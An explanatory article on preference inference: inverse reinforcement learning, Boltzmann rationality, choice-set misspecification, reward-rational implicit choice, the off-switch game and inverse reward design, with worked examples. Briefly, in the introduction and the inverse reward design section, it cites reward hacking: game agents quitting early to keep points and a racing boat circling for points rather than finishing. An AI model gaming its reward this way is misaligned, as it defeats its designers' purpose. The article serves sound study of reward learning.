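# Inverse reward design and preference inference: what learning methods assume about a person's rationality and options

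## How does a machine infer what someone wants from what they chose?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Its best-known form in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program (the learner) observes behaviour and infers a reward function. This is a rule that scores behaviour and stands for what the person wants. Inverse reward design, a later method, applies the same reasoning to a reward function that an engineer wrote by hand, treating it as evidence of the engineer's aims. In both cases, behaviour alone is not enough to identify what the person wants. Someone who takes the slow road home may like the view, may not know about the motorway, or may have missed the turn. To weigh these explanations, the learner has to make assumptions about which options the person had and how well the person chooses among them.

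In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and a program finds, by trial and error, behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. This is useful because reward functions are hard to write. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what a suitable one would be for a household robot or for a car in a busy city, and they mention agents that left a game early because they would have lost points by staying.

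### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from the counter to the table. A state is everything relevant about one moment, including the arm's position, the cup's tilt and the amount of coffee left. An action is one push of the joystick, which takes the arm from one state to the next. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from the counter to the table. The states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states together make up a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

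Features are measured properties of a trajectory, such as the fraction of the coffee spilled and the number of seconds taken. A reward function turns the features into a single number, usually by weighting them and adding them up. One person's might be

reward = −10 × (fraction spilled) − 0.1 × (seconds taken),

so that losing the whole cup is as bad as taking 100 extra seconds. Someone in a hurry would have a smaller first weight or a larger second one. If the learner already has the right list of features, inferring what the person wants comes down to inferring the weights.

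### From one answer to a spread of answers

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000) then presented algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, all behaviour is optimal. To choose among the candidates, they favoured reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, added a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in most states. These criteria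 are sensible, but the observed behaviour provides no evidence for them.

Even unlimited data can leave several reward functions equally well supported, a condition called partial identifiability. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, gives an example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it in that state. This reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but in general it is not the person's. The difference matters when the environment changes, because two reward functions that predict the same route today may predict different routes once a bridge closes.

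*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of choosing just one. In the paper's opening example, the best action in one state leads at random to any of three states, and a high reward at any of the three would explain why the agent keeps taking that action. The method starts with a probability for each reward function (the prior) and revises it in light of the evidence (the posterior). It also allows for mistakes by the person. The chance of an action rises exponentially with the total reward that the action makes possible, multiplied by a number that expresses confidence in the person's skill, so a slightly worse action is only somewhat less likely. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that had not quite finished learning or that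 planned too few steps ahead. It recovered the true rewards more closely than Ng and Russell's method did. They also proved that a learner who wants to act well on average can average the reward functions, weighted by the posterior, and do whatever is best for that average.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential to whole trajectories instead of single actions. Among the probability distributions over trajectories that match the person's average features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, because it adds no preference that the data do not call for. This makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

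Applying the exponential to actions gives different predictions from applying it to trajectories. If three equally good roads lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch, an action-level model assigns 50% to each of the two turns at A, so the two roads with the shared start get 25% each and the third gets 50%. Ziebart and colleagues' trajectory-level model assigns each road a third. On the way back from B, the forks come in different places, so the action-level probabilities change even though the roads are the same.

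Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. On trips the model had not seen, its predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. This was slightly more than the 77.3% for the action-by-action model, and more than the 72.4% for simply predicting the fastest route. To save computation, they compared each trip with a smaller class of "reasonably good paths" instead of every path through the city, which assumes that the drivers were choosing only among those paths.

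The approach has since grown a great deal. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### The likelihood and the update

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the exponential assumption in a general form, with the options in plain view. Let C be the choice set, the options among which the person is choosing. Let c be the option the person picks and r(c) its reward. Then

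$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

A person who behaves this way is Boltzmann-rational, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option. In between, the person makes mistakes, but those that lose more reward are rarer. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5.

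Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming that a person comes, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, and assuming as little as possible beyond that. A wider margin gives a lower β. Economists derive the same formula differently, in an approach that Rawat and Rust trace to work by Daniel McFadden in 1973 and by Rust himself in 1987. They assume that the person chooses perfectly, but that part of the reward is visible only to the person. If this hidden part follows a particular bell-like distribution, the choices look to an outsider exactly like Boltzmann noise. The two fields therefore calculate the same probabilities but disagree about whether an odd choice is a mistake or reflects a taste that the analyst failed to measure.

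Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior:

$$P(r \mid c, C) = \frac{P(c \mid r, C)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', C)\,P(r')}$$

Here P(r) is the prior, and the sum runs over all candidate reward functions. A reward function gains probability when it makes the observed choice more likely than the other candidates do. If the person makes several independent choices, the likelihoods multiply.

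The choice set appears in one place only, the denominator of the likelihood. Dividing top and bottom by exp(β r(c)) makes its role plainer:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{1}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\,[r(c') - r(c)])}$$

The chosen option contributes a 1 to the sum, and each of the others contributes a comparison with it. If C contains only c, the likelihood is 1 under every reward function, so the posterior equals the prior. This is correct because a person without alternatives reveals no preference. A choice is evidence only against the options the person rejected, but the learner also treats any option it wrongly includes in C as rejected.

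The formula fits many kinds of feedback besides demonstrations, including comparisons. When a learner asks someone which of two trajectories is better, it knows the choice set C because it presented both options. In a demonstration, nobody lists the options, so learning methods usually assume the person could have produced any trajectory the robot can physically follow. Jeon and colleagues call such an implicit set risky because the learner never observes it.

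### The spilled coffee, step by step

The robot arm with the coffee comes from Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), who use it in *I Know What You Meant* to show how badly that assumption can go wrong. Their user wants to keep the cup upright but is clumsy with the joystick and can do no better than spilling 75% of the coffee.

To put numbers on it, let the user have just two options, spilling 75% or spilling 100%, and suppose the user spills 75%. The learner considers two reward functions, equally likely beforehand. Under "upright" the reward is minus the fraction spilled. Under "spill" it is plus the fraction spilled. Set β = 5. The quantities that go into the likelihood are these:

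| Coffee spilled | exp(β r) under "upright" | exp(β r) under "spill" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.287 | 3.49 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 12.18 |
| 75% | 0.0235 | 42.52 |
| 100% | 0.0067 | 148.41 |

The true choice set is the bottom two rows. Under "upright" they add up to 0.0303, so the chance of choosing to spill 75% is 0.0235 / 0.0303, or about 0.78. Under "spill" they add up to 190.9, so the chance is 42.52 / 190.9, or about 0.22. With equal priors, the posterior probability of "upright" is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22), or 78%. This is a sensible conclusion, because the user avoided the worse of two bad outcomes.

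If the learner instead assumes that all five rows were possible, the numerators stay the same, but the denominators rise to 1.399 under "upright" and 207.6 under "spill". The chance of spilling 75% is then about 0.017 under "upright" and 0.205 under "spill", so the posterior for "upright" drops to 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.205), or about 8%. Almost all of the drop comes from the "upright" column, where the three imaginary options make up nearly all of the denominator, because a user who wanted the cup upright and could have spilled nothing would hardly ever have spilled 75%.

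This difference changes what the robot does next. Suppose the robot can achieve any of the five outcomes when it moves on its own, and it follows Ramachandran and Amir's rule of acting on the average reward function. With the true choice set, the average still penalises spilling, so the robot carries the cup without spilling anything and does better than the user did. With the inflated set, the average rewards spilling, so the robot tips out the whole cup, which is worse than anything the user showed it.

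More demonstrations make the error worse. After three identical demonstrations, the learner with the true set assigns "upright" a probability of 97.7%, while the learner with the inflated set assigns it about 1 in 1,800.

### Three assumptions that can fail

A human model is everything the learner assumes about how a person with a given reward function would act. Misspecification is any difference between that model and how the person actually acts, or between the assumed choice set and the options the person actually had. Three sources of misspecification are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes.

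A learner can assume the wrong choice set, as in the coffee example, where it overestimated what the user was able to do. It can also wrongly include options the person could have chosen but didn't notice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A learner that counts both packets as options will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

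A learner can have the right choice set but assume the wrong degree of rationality, β. If β is too high, the learner mistakes errors for preferences, and if it is too low, the learner gives good evidence too little weight. In the coffee example with the true choice set, the probability of "upright" is 56% at β = 1, 78% at β = 5 and 99.3% at β = 20. These figures also depend on the units of reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Adjusting β does not correct for a wrong choice set. With all five options in the set, the posterior favours "spill" at every positive β. Lowering β from 5 to 1 raises the probability of "upright" only from 8% to 38%, and at β = 0 it is the initial 50%, because the learner learns nothing from the choice.

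Finally, a method can assume the wrong pattern of errors. In the Boltzmann formula, one mistake is more likely than another only if it loses less reward. Real mistakes often lean in one direction. A user who sits at a bad angle to the cup and always misjudges its tilt the same way differs from a careful user in more than the amount of noise, and no single β describes both. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object on these grounds to how language models are currently trained on people's judgements. A fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise, even when a known cognitive bias produced it. The pattern of errors may also change as the person practises. A new user of the joystick may spill most of the cup on Monday and almost none by Friday, while wanting the same thing all week.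 Ramachandran and Amir assumed that a person's way of acting stays the same throughout, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several later methods keep that assumption, including some designed to learn how people fall short of the best choice.

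## How can very different kinds of feedback all be read as choices?

The likelihood formula needs a reward for every option, but a reward function scores only trajectories. It therefore can't directly score a shove to a robot's arm, a sentence or a press of the off button. Jeon and colleagues translate each option into the robot behaviour it stands for and score that behaviour. They call this approach reward-rational (implicit) choice.

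The translation is the grounding function, written ψ. For an option c, ψ(c) is a trajectory, or a probability distribution over trajectories if the option leaves room for several. With ξ for a trajectory, the likelihood becomes

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

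The only change is that an option's reward is the average reward of the trajectories it stands for. To learn from a new kind of feedback, a researcher only has to specify a choice set and a grounding function.

As β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option, and each choice turns into a set of inequalities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)] \quad \text{for every } c' \in C$$

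The learner can discard any reward function that violates one of these inequalities. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot may cross a rug on its way to a goal. When a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, their choice rules out weights that favour the rug but doesn't show whether the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration of the better path shows both, because its choice set includes paths that never reach the goal.

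| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for | Is the set shown or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself | Shown |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | Itself | Assumed |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position | Assumed |
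| Switching off | Press, or do nothing | Press: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Nothing: the planned trajectory | Assumed |
| Language | Every instruction that suits the task | All trajectories consistent with the instruction, equally likely | Assumed |
| Reward and punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person expected it to do | Shown, but the learner must guess the expected trajectory |
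| State of the world | Every state the person could have left behind | All past trajectories ending in that state, equally likely | Assumed |

A reward function that an engineer writes by hand also fits, as a choice among those the engineer could have written.

A push moves a robot's arm at one moment only, so the grounding spreads the change along the path and keeps the two ends fixed. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot that also updated its reward function needed fewer corrections to follow the path the person wanted than one that only bent its path in this way. For reward and punishment, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports that the numbers people give depend on how the agent is currently behaving. This is why Jeon and colleagues read −1 as "worse than I expected" rather than as a score.

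### Pressing the off switch

The idea of treating a press of an off switch as evidence comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot has one possible action and is unsure whether it would help or harm the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. A rational person presses the switch exactly when the action would do harm, so a press is evidence of harm in a way that a power cut caused by lightning is not. With such a person, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks both help and harm are possible. With a person who makes mistakes, the value of waiting depends on how unsure the robot is and how unreliable the person is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler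 an off switch.

Jeon and colleagues extend this one-step game to whole trajectories. Suppose the robot arm with the coffee is about to swing the cup over an open laptop, and the person presses the button to freeze the arm. The learner starts with two equally likely reward functions. Both subtract 0.3 if the coffee never arrives, and one of them, "careful", also subtracts 1 for passing over the laptop. Freezing the arm scores −0.3 under both. Carrying on scores −1 under "careful" and 0 under the other. At β = 5, the person presses with probability 97% if "careful" is true and 18% otherwise, so a press raises the probability of "careful" from 50% to 84%.

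Doing nothing is also a choice. If the person does not press, the probability of "careful" falls to about 3%. This is reasonable if the person was watching. If the person had left the room, they had only one option, so not pressing revealed nothing about their preferences. A learner that assumes they had two options will still conclude that the laptop hardly matters to them.

A stop also provides only narrow information. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that the resulting inequality involves only the features of states and actions along the interrupted trajectory, so the stop gives no information about features absent from the planned path.

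### "Do not go into the water"

A robot can obey this instruction perfectly by standing still. Jeon and colleagues point out that it would be wrong to read the instruction that way, because a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

Suppose the robot can either stand still or walk round the lake to the far side. Under the reward function "get across", walking round has reward 1 and standing still has reward 0. Under "stay put", the values are reversed. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with both trajectories, so its average reward is 0.5 under either reward function, and on its own it is no evidence for either. Now suppose the person could also have said "stay still", which has reward 0 under "get across" and 1 under "stay put". At β = 5, a person who wants the robot to get across chooses the instruction about water 92% of the time, and one who wants it to stay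 put chooses it 8% of the time. With equal priors, hearing that instruction therefore raises the probability of "get across" from 50% to 92%, entirely because the person could have said "stay still" instead.

Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their version is equivalent to a standard model of it, the rational speech acts model. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) illustrate the model with someone who says she ate some of the cookies. She probably did not eat them all, since "all" would have been more precise. They also warn that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong conclusions. For example, the listener has to judge whether the speaker is thinking only of the present situation or of many future ones. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) reports that listeners overgeneralise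 when they overestimate how far ahead the speaker is looking, and then do worse than listeners who take the words literally. A listener who infers both the reward and how far ahead the speaker is looking avoids this problem, but draws more cautious conclusions.

### Evidence left lying around

The feedback in the last row of the table requires no communication. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a purple door without mentioning the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is intact. Since many ways of crossing the room would have broken it, the robot can infer that Alice avoided it on purpose. In another of the paper's simulated rooms, the robot received no task, saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and went on to pick more.

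The original method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state. To treat this as a choice among states, Jeon and colleagues had to average the rewards of those pasts instead and put the average in the exponential. The two versions generally give different answers. Sensible pasts dominate the original sum because they are more likely, whereas in the revised version a foolish past that ends in the same state counts as much as a sensible one. The original therefore seems the better model of how a room comes to look as it does, even though it fits the formalism less neatly.

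Shah and colleagues also report a failure in which the robot walked through the vase. This happened when the vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice and the robot was given her starting position. An intact vase is evidence that Alice cared about it only if she might otherwise have broken it. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot hand-written features and a perfect model of how the room works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single observed state.

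### Options shown and options assumed

Jeon and colleagues call a choice set explicit if the person sees the options and implicit if the learner has to assume them. An implicit set has the advantage that it can include more options than anyone could display. A person who demonstrates one path through a room, for example, has in effect compared it with a great many others.

The drawback is that errors in an implicit set can't be seen in the data or the calculations. Anyone can check which two trajectories a comparison offered, but there is no record of what else a person could have demonstrated or said, or of whether they could reach the off button. The probabilities add up to one whatever the learner puts in C, so a wrong set produces no visible error. In the coffee example, the learner with three imaginary options simply grew more confident in the wrong answer.

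### Why the Boltzmann rule?

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice: they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Jeon and colleagues turn this into the condition on averages mentioned earlier, with ε for the margin by which the person's expected reward falls short of the best available:

$$\sum_{c \in C} p(c)\, r(\psi(c)) = \max_{c \in C} r(\psi(c)) - \varepsilon$$

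Many probability distributions satisfy this condition. Like Ziebart and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c). Maximising entropy under this condition, with the probabilities summing to one, gives log p(c) = β r(ψ(c)) + a constant, where β is the Lagrange multiplier for the condition on reward. Taking exponentials gives the Boltzmann rule.

For a given set of options, each ε corresponds to one β. With two options one unit of reward apart, ε is the chance of picking the worse one, so an ε of 0.27 gives β = 1 and an ε of 0.5 gives β = 0. A larger ε makes β negative, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. If there are instead nine options that are each one unit worse than the best, an ε of 0.27 gives a β of about 3.2. A person who always loses the same amount on average therefore has no single β across tasks.

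The derivation is a good reason to use the rule when average loss is all one knows about a person. It is weaker as an account of satisficing, because Simon's satisficer never takes an option below the threshold, while a Boltzmann-rational person occasionally picks a terrible one. Experiments are needed to test whether people's mistakes follow this pattern.

### Which kind of feedback to ask for

Treating all feedback as choices lets a learner combine different kinds. If the pieces of feedback are independent, the learner multiplies their likelihoods, each computed with its own choice set, grounding and β. The learner can also calculate which kind of question would be most informative on average.

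Jeon and colleagues tried this with demonstrations and comparisons in eight coloured grids, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on the red, green and blue in each square. At each of ten steps, the learner selected the feedback expected to leave the smallest set of possible reward functions. Averaged over 50 true reward functions, demonstrations ruled out many possibilities at first but few later, while comparisons worked more slowly but ruled out more in the end. The learner that could use both did best by selecting demonstrations first and comparisons later.

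Larian and colleagues find the same pattern and explain it. With five requests of one kind, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards most, because each demonstration implies many inequalities and a comparison implies only one. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed them down most, because they can compare any two trajectories, whereas a demonstration ranks the best trajectory only against others from the same starting point. This order did not hold in a grid with lava, where random requests for emergency stops led to better behaviour than random requests for comparisons. This was because the stops came just before the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it.

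Both analyses of how far feedback narrows the reward assume a person who makes no mistakes, which probably makes late comparisons look more informative than they are. By that stage, the useful questions compare nearly equal trajectories, and a Boltzmann-rational person answers such questions almost at random. People also have preferences about how to give feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which users preferred to re-rank trajectories when the robot had many possible actions, but to improve a trajectory slightly when the task was complex.

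### The kind of feedback as evidence

Multiplying the likelihoods is no longer safe when the person decides which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it has revealed something by not correcting it. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice and model it with the same rule:

$$P(C_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_0\, \bar r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_0\, \bar r_j)}$$

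Here C_i is the choice set for one kind of feedback, r̄_i is the average reward the person would get by using it, and β₀ measures how carefully the person chooses between kinds of feedback.

One test of the idea used a simulated grid with a goal and some lava, where the person could either correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so switching off was best, and a learner that took into account the choice between the two kinds of feedback (the meta-choice) became surer that lava was bad. In the other layout, a correction was best, and the learner could treat the person's decision not to switch the robot off as evidence that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, this learner had lower regret than one that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew with β₀.

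When the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random but the learner treated that choice as deliberate, the posterior was badly wrong and regret was high. A wrong value of β₀ did little harm if the person was at least moderately careful. A real user may press the off button because it is the only control they know, so a designer would need some evidence that users choose deliberately before drawing conclusions from the kind of feedback they give.

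### Feedback that does not fit

The formalism fails when different options have the same grounding. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) wrote six kinds of feedback in the formalism, including a rating from 1 to 10. Every possible score is grounded in the same trajectory, the one the person is rating. The likelihood formula therefore makes all ten scores equally probable under every reward function, and the learner learns nothing from the rating. Metz and colleagues instead treat the score as a direct measurement of the reward and fit it by ordinary regression.

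Language has a milder version of the problem. A traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" could have called the same flight "the expensive one", so the wording suggests that the airline matters more to them than the price. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, collected 2,568 such requests from pairs of people playing a flight-booking game. Their model, in which the reward influences the words both directly and through the choice of flight, was 12% more accurate in relative terms than models that treat language only as a description of actions.

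The basic model of the off switch also ignores the effort of stepping in and the fact that the person can't see the robot's planned trajectory. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) accounts for both. In its model, a person takes over when their own action would be better than what they expect the robot to do, by enough to justify the effort of intervening. A robot trained this way matched or beat five alternatives on four simulated tasks, but it had an advantage because the simulated people intervened according to the same model.

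Real people may not weigh single actions at all. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's next action was about as good when people took over as when they did not. People took over after stretches in which the robot had stopped making progress or was losing ground. Their corrections were often poor. Judged against a well-trained reference policy, the corrections lost more value than human demonstrations did.

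The finding does not rule out a choice between whole trajectories, because these were takeovers rather than presses of an off switch, and a person who watches a robot stall may reasonably expect it to keep stalling. But it is evidence against reading an intervention as a judgment of the robot's latest action, or a correction as the best one the person could imagine.

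## What does a hand-written reward function reveal about its designer's aims?

An engineer who writes a reward function by hand is choosing among options, so a learner can treat the result as evidence of what the engineer wants, just as it can a physical push or a verbal instruction. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the idea with an engineer, Alice, whose robot must cross dirt paths and lawns to reach a target. Alice writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass, and it works everywhere she tests it. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and drives into it because her reward function has no penalty for lava.

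Alice wrote a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward function that would penalise lava. Proxies fail in two common ways. Negative side effects occur when the designer leaves out something that matters. Reward hacking occurs when the robot scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose, like the boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Designers can't list every such case in advance, so inverse reward design (IRD) treats the proxy as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular environments in mind, and infers the true reward function from it.

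### The design problem and its inverse

A reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward function r\*, which the designer knows only implicitly;
- a training environment M̃, with states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards;
- a set R̃ of proxy reward functions that the designer could write;
- an agent model, which gives the trajectories the designer expects the robot to follow in M̃ under each proxy.

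The designer must choose a proxy from R̃ that makes the robot behave well by the standard of r\*. This definition of the designer's task comes from Satinder Singh and others, who studied agents with limited abilities, which can do better with a reward function other than the true one. In IRD, the designer is the one with limited abilities.

In the inverse problem, the learner is given the training environment, the set of proxies, the agent model and the proxy the designer picked. It has to infer the true reward function, r\*, from a space of candidates, which requires an assumption about how designers choose proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as judged by r\*, whether or not it works elsewhere.

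The assumption fits how people design reward functions. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), even experts commonly arrive at them by trial and error. A designer who keeps editing until the robot behaves well in every test ends up with a proxy that satisfies the assumption, even if the first draft did not.

### From the assumption to a posterior

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. Let φ̃ be the average features of the trajectories the robot follows in the training environment when its reward function is the proxy w̃. A designer whose true weights are w then gets an average reward of wᵀφ̃ from writing w̃. If the designer is Boltzmann-rational, the likelihood is

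$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi(v))\, dv$$

Here v runs over every proxy the designer could have written, and φ(v) is the average feature vector that v would have produced in training. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

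This is the general choice formula, where the designer chooses from the set of proxies and each proxy is grounded in the behaviour it produces in training.

The proxy's weights affect the posterior only through φ̃, so two proxies that produce the same training behaviour count as the same evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose Alice had thought of lava and added a penalty of 100 as a precaution, although none of her test maps contained lava. The learner would ignore the penalty, even though it is evidence about her aims. A colleague reading her code would take it into account, because people seldom write down a penalty without a reason.

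### Why the normaliser is expensive

To compute the term of Z̃(w) for a proxy v, the learner has to work out how the robot would behave in the training environment if v were its reward function. That is a planning problem, and with continuous weights there are infinitely many proxies. The learner can't drop Z̃(w) as a constant, because it varies with w. If many proxies would have served a designer with weights w equally well, her choice of this one is weak evidence for w. Statisticians call a likelihood with such a normaliser doubly intractable, because the posterior has its own normaliser too.

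Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first replaces the integral with a sum over N randomly sampled proxies and adds the candidate w itself as one more proxy:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_i)$$

"Inverse Reward Design" reports that it helped to add the candidate weights w to the sample used to estimate the normalizing constant, Ẑ(w). This is probably because a designer whose true weights are w could do very well by writing down w. If the sample misses the behaviour that w produces, Ẑ(w) is too small and w looks more probable than it should.

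The formula above differs slightly from the ones Hadfield-Menell and colleagues printed. The preprint gives the first term as wᵀφ_w, with no exponential. That can't be right, because the term, and so the resulting probability, could be negative. The conference version has exp(wᵀφ_w), which still lacks the β. Every proxy enters the integral in the same way, so the first term needs the β too.

The second approximation integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

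$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

With this normaliser, the posterior is the one that Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method would produce from demonstrations. The learner computes what the robot would do in training under the proxy, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A higher β means more trust in the designer, and so more imaginary demonstrations.

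The second method takes much less computation, but it also changes the choice set from proxies to trajectories. The set of trajectories includes pointless wandering that no sensible proxy would produce. It also includes each trajectory only once, whereas a sum over proxies includes a behaviour once for every proxy that leads to it. The two normalisers can therefore give different posteriors for the same proxy.

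### Why the lava weight stays open

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava feature is zero on every trajectory there. The average reward in the numerator is then

$$w^\top \tilde\phi = w_{\text{target}}\,\tilde\phi_{\text{target}} + w_{\text{dirt}}\,\tilde\phi_{\text{dirt}} + w_{\text{grass}}\,\tilde\phi_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{lava}} \times 0$$

and the same zero appears in every term of Z̃(w). The lava weight drops out of the likelihood altogether. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior on the lava weight equals the prior, so the learner remains as unsure about lava as it was before it saw the proxy. Meanwhile it may have become quite sure about grass, which the robot could have crossed in training and didn't.

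The same reasoning applies to one kind of reward hacking. Suppose the robot has two terrain sensors that always give the same reading in training. Only the sum of their weights affects the robot's behaviour there, so the learner can infer the sum but not how it is divided between the sensors. A proxy that relies entirely on one sensor and a true reward function that relies on the other are equally consistent with everything Alice saw. When the sensors give different readings for a patch of ground, the learner is therefore uncertain about the patch's reward.

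### Planning for the worst case

A posterior like this is useful only if the robot's planning accounts for the uncertainty. Planning with the average reward function, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, ignores it. Suppose the direct route crosses one patch of lava and has a reward of −1 plus the lava's weight, while a detour has a reward of −4. If the posterior gives the lava three equally likely weights of −10, 0 and +10, the average weight is 0, so the robot takes the direct route over the lava.

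Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning instead. They draw a sample of weights from the posterior and look for the trajectory that does best under the worst of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

In the example, the worst case for the direct route is −11 and the detour always scores −4, so the robot takes the detour. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that takes the worst weights separately at every step. It was considerably more robust, which they suggest is related to sampling. A planner that uses one set of weights for a whole trajectory needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, while a planner that takes the minimum at each step only needs one pessimistic sample for each kind.

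Rewards have no natural zero, which causes a problem for worst-case planning but not for averaging. Suppose the posterior contains two reward functions. The first scores a dirt route 5 and a grass route 3, and the second scores dirt 1 and grass 2. The worst cases are 1 for dirt and 2 for grass, so the robot takes the grass. Now add 4 to both of the second function's scores, making them 5 and 6. Each reward function still prefers the same route as before, but the worst cases are now 5 for dirt and 3 for grass, so the robot takes the dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the features by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged, so the robot can't tell from the evidence which version is right.

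The planner therefore needs a reference point, a behaviour that scores the same under every sampled reward function. If the reference point is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average behaviour in training, the robot tries to do what it would have done there. A third option adjusts for the total reward the environment offers. The training average worked best in a preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

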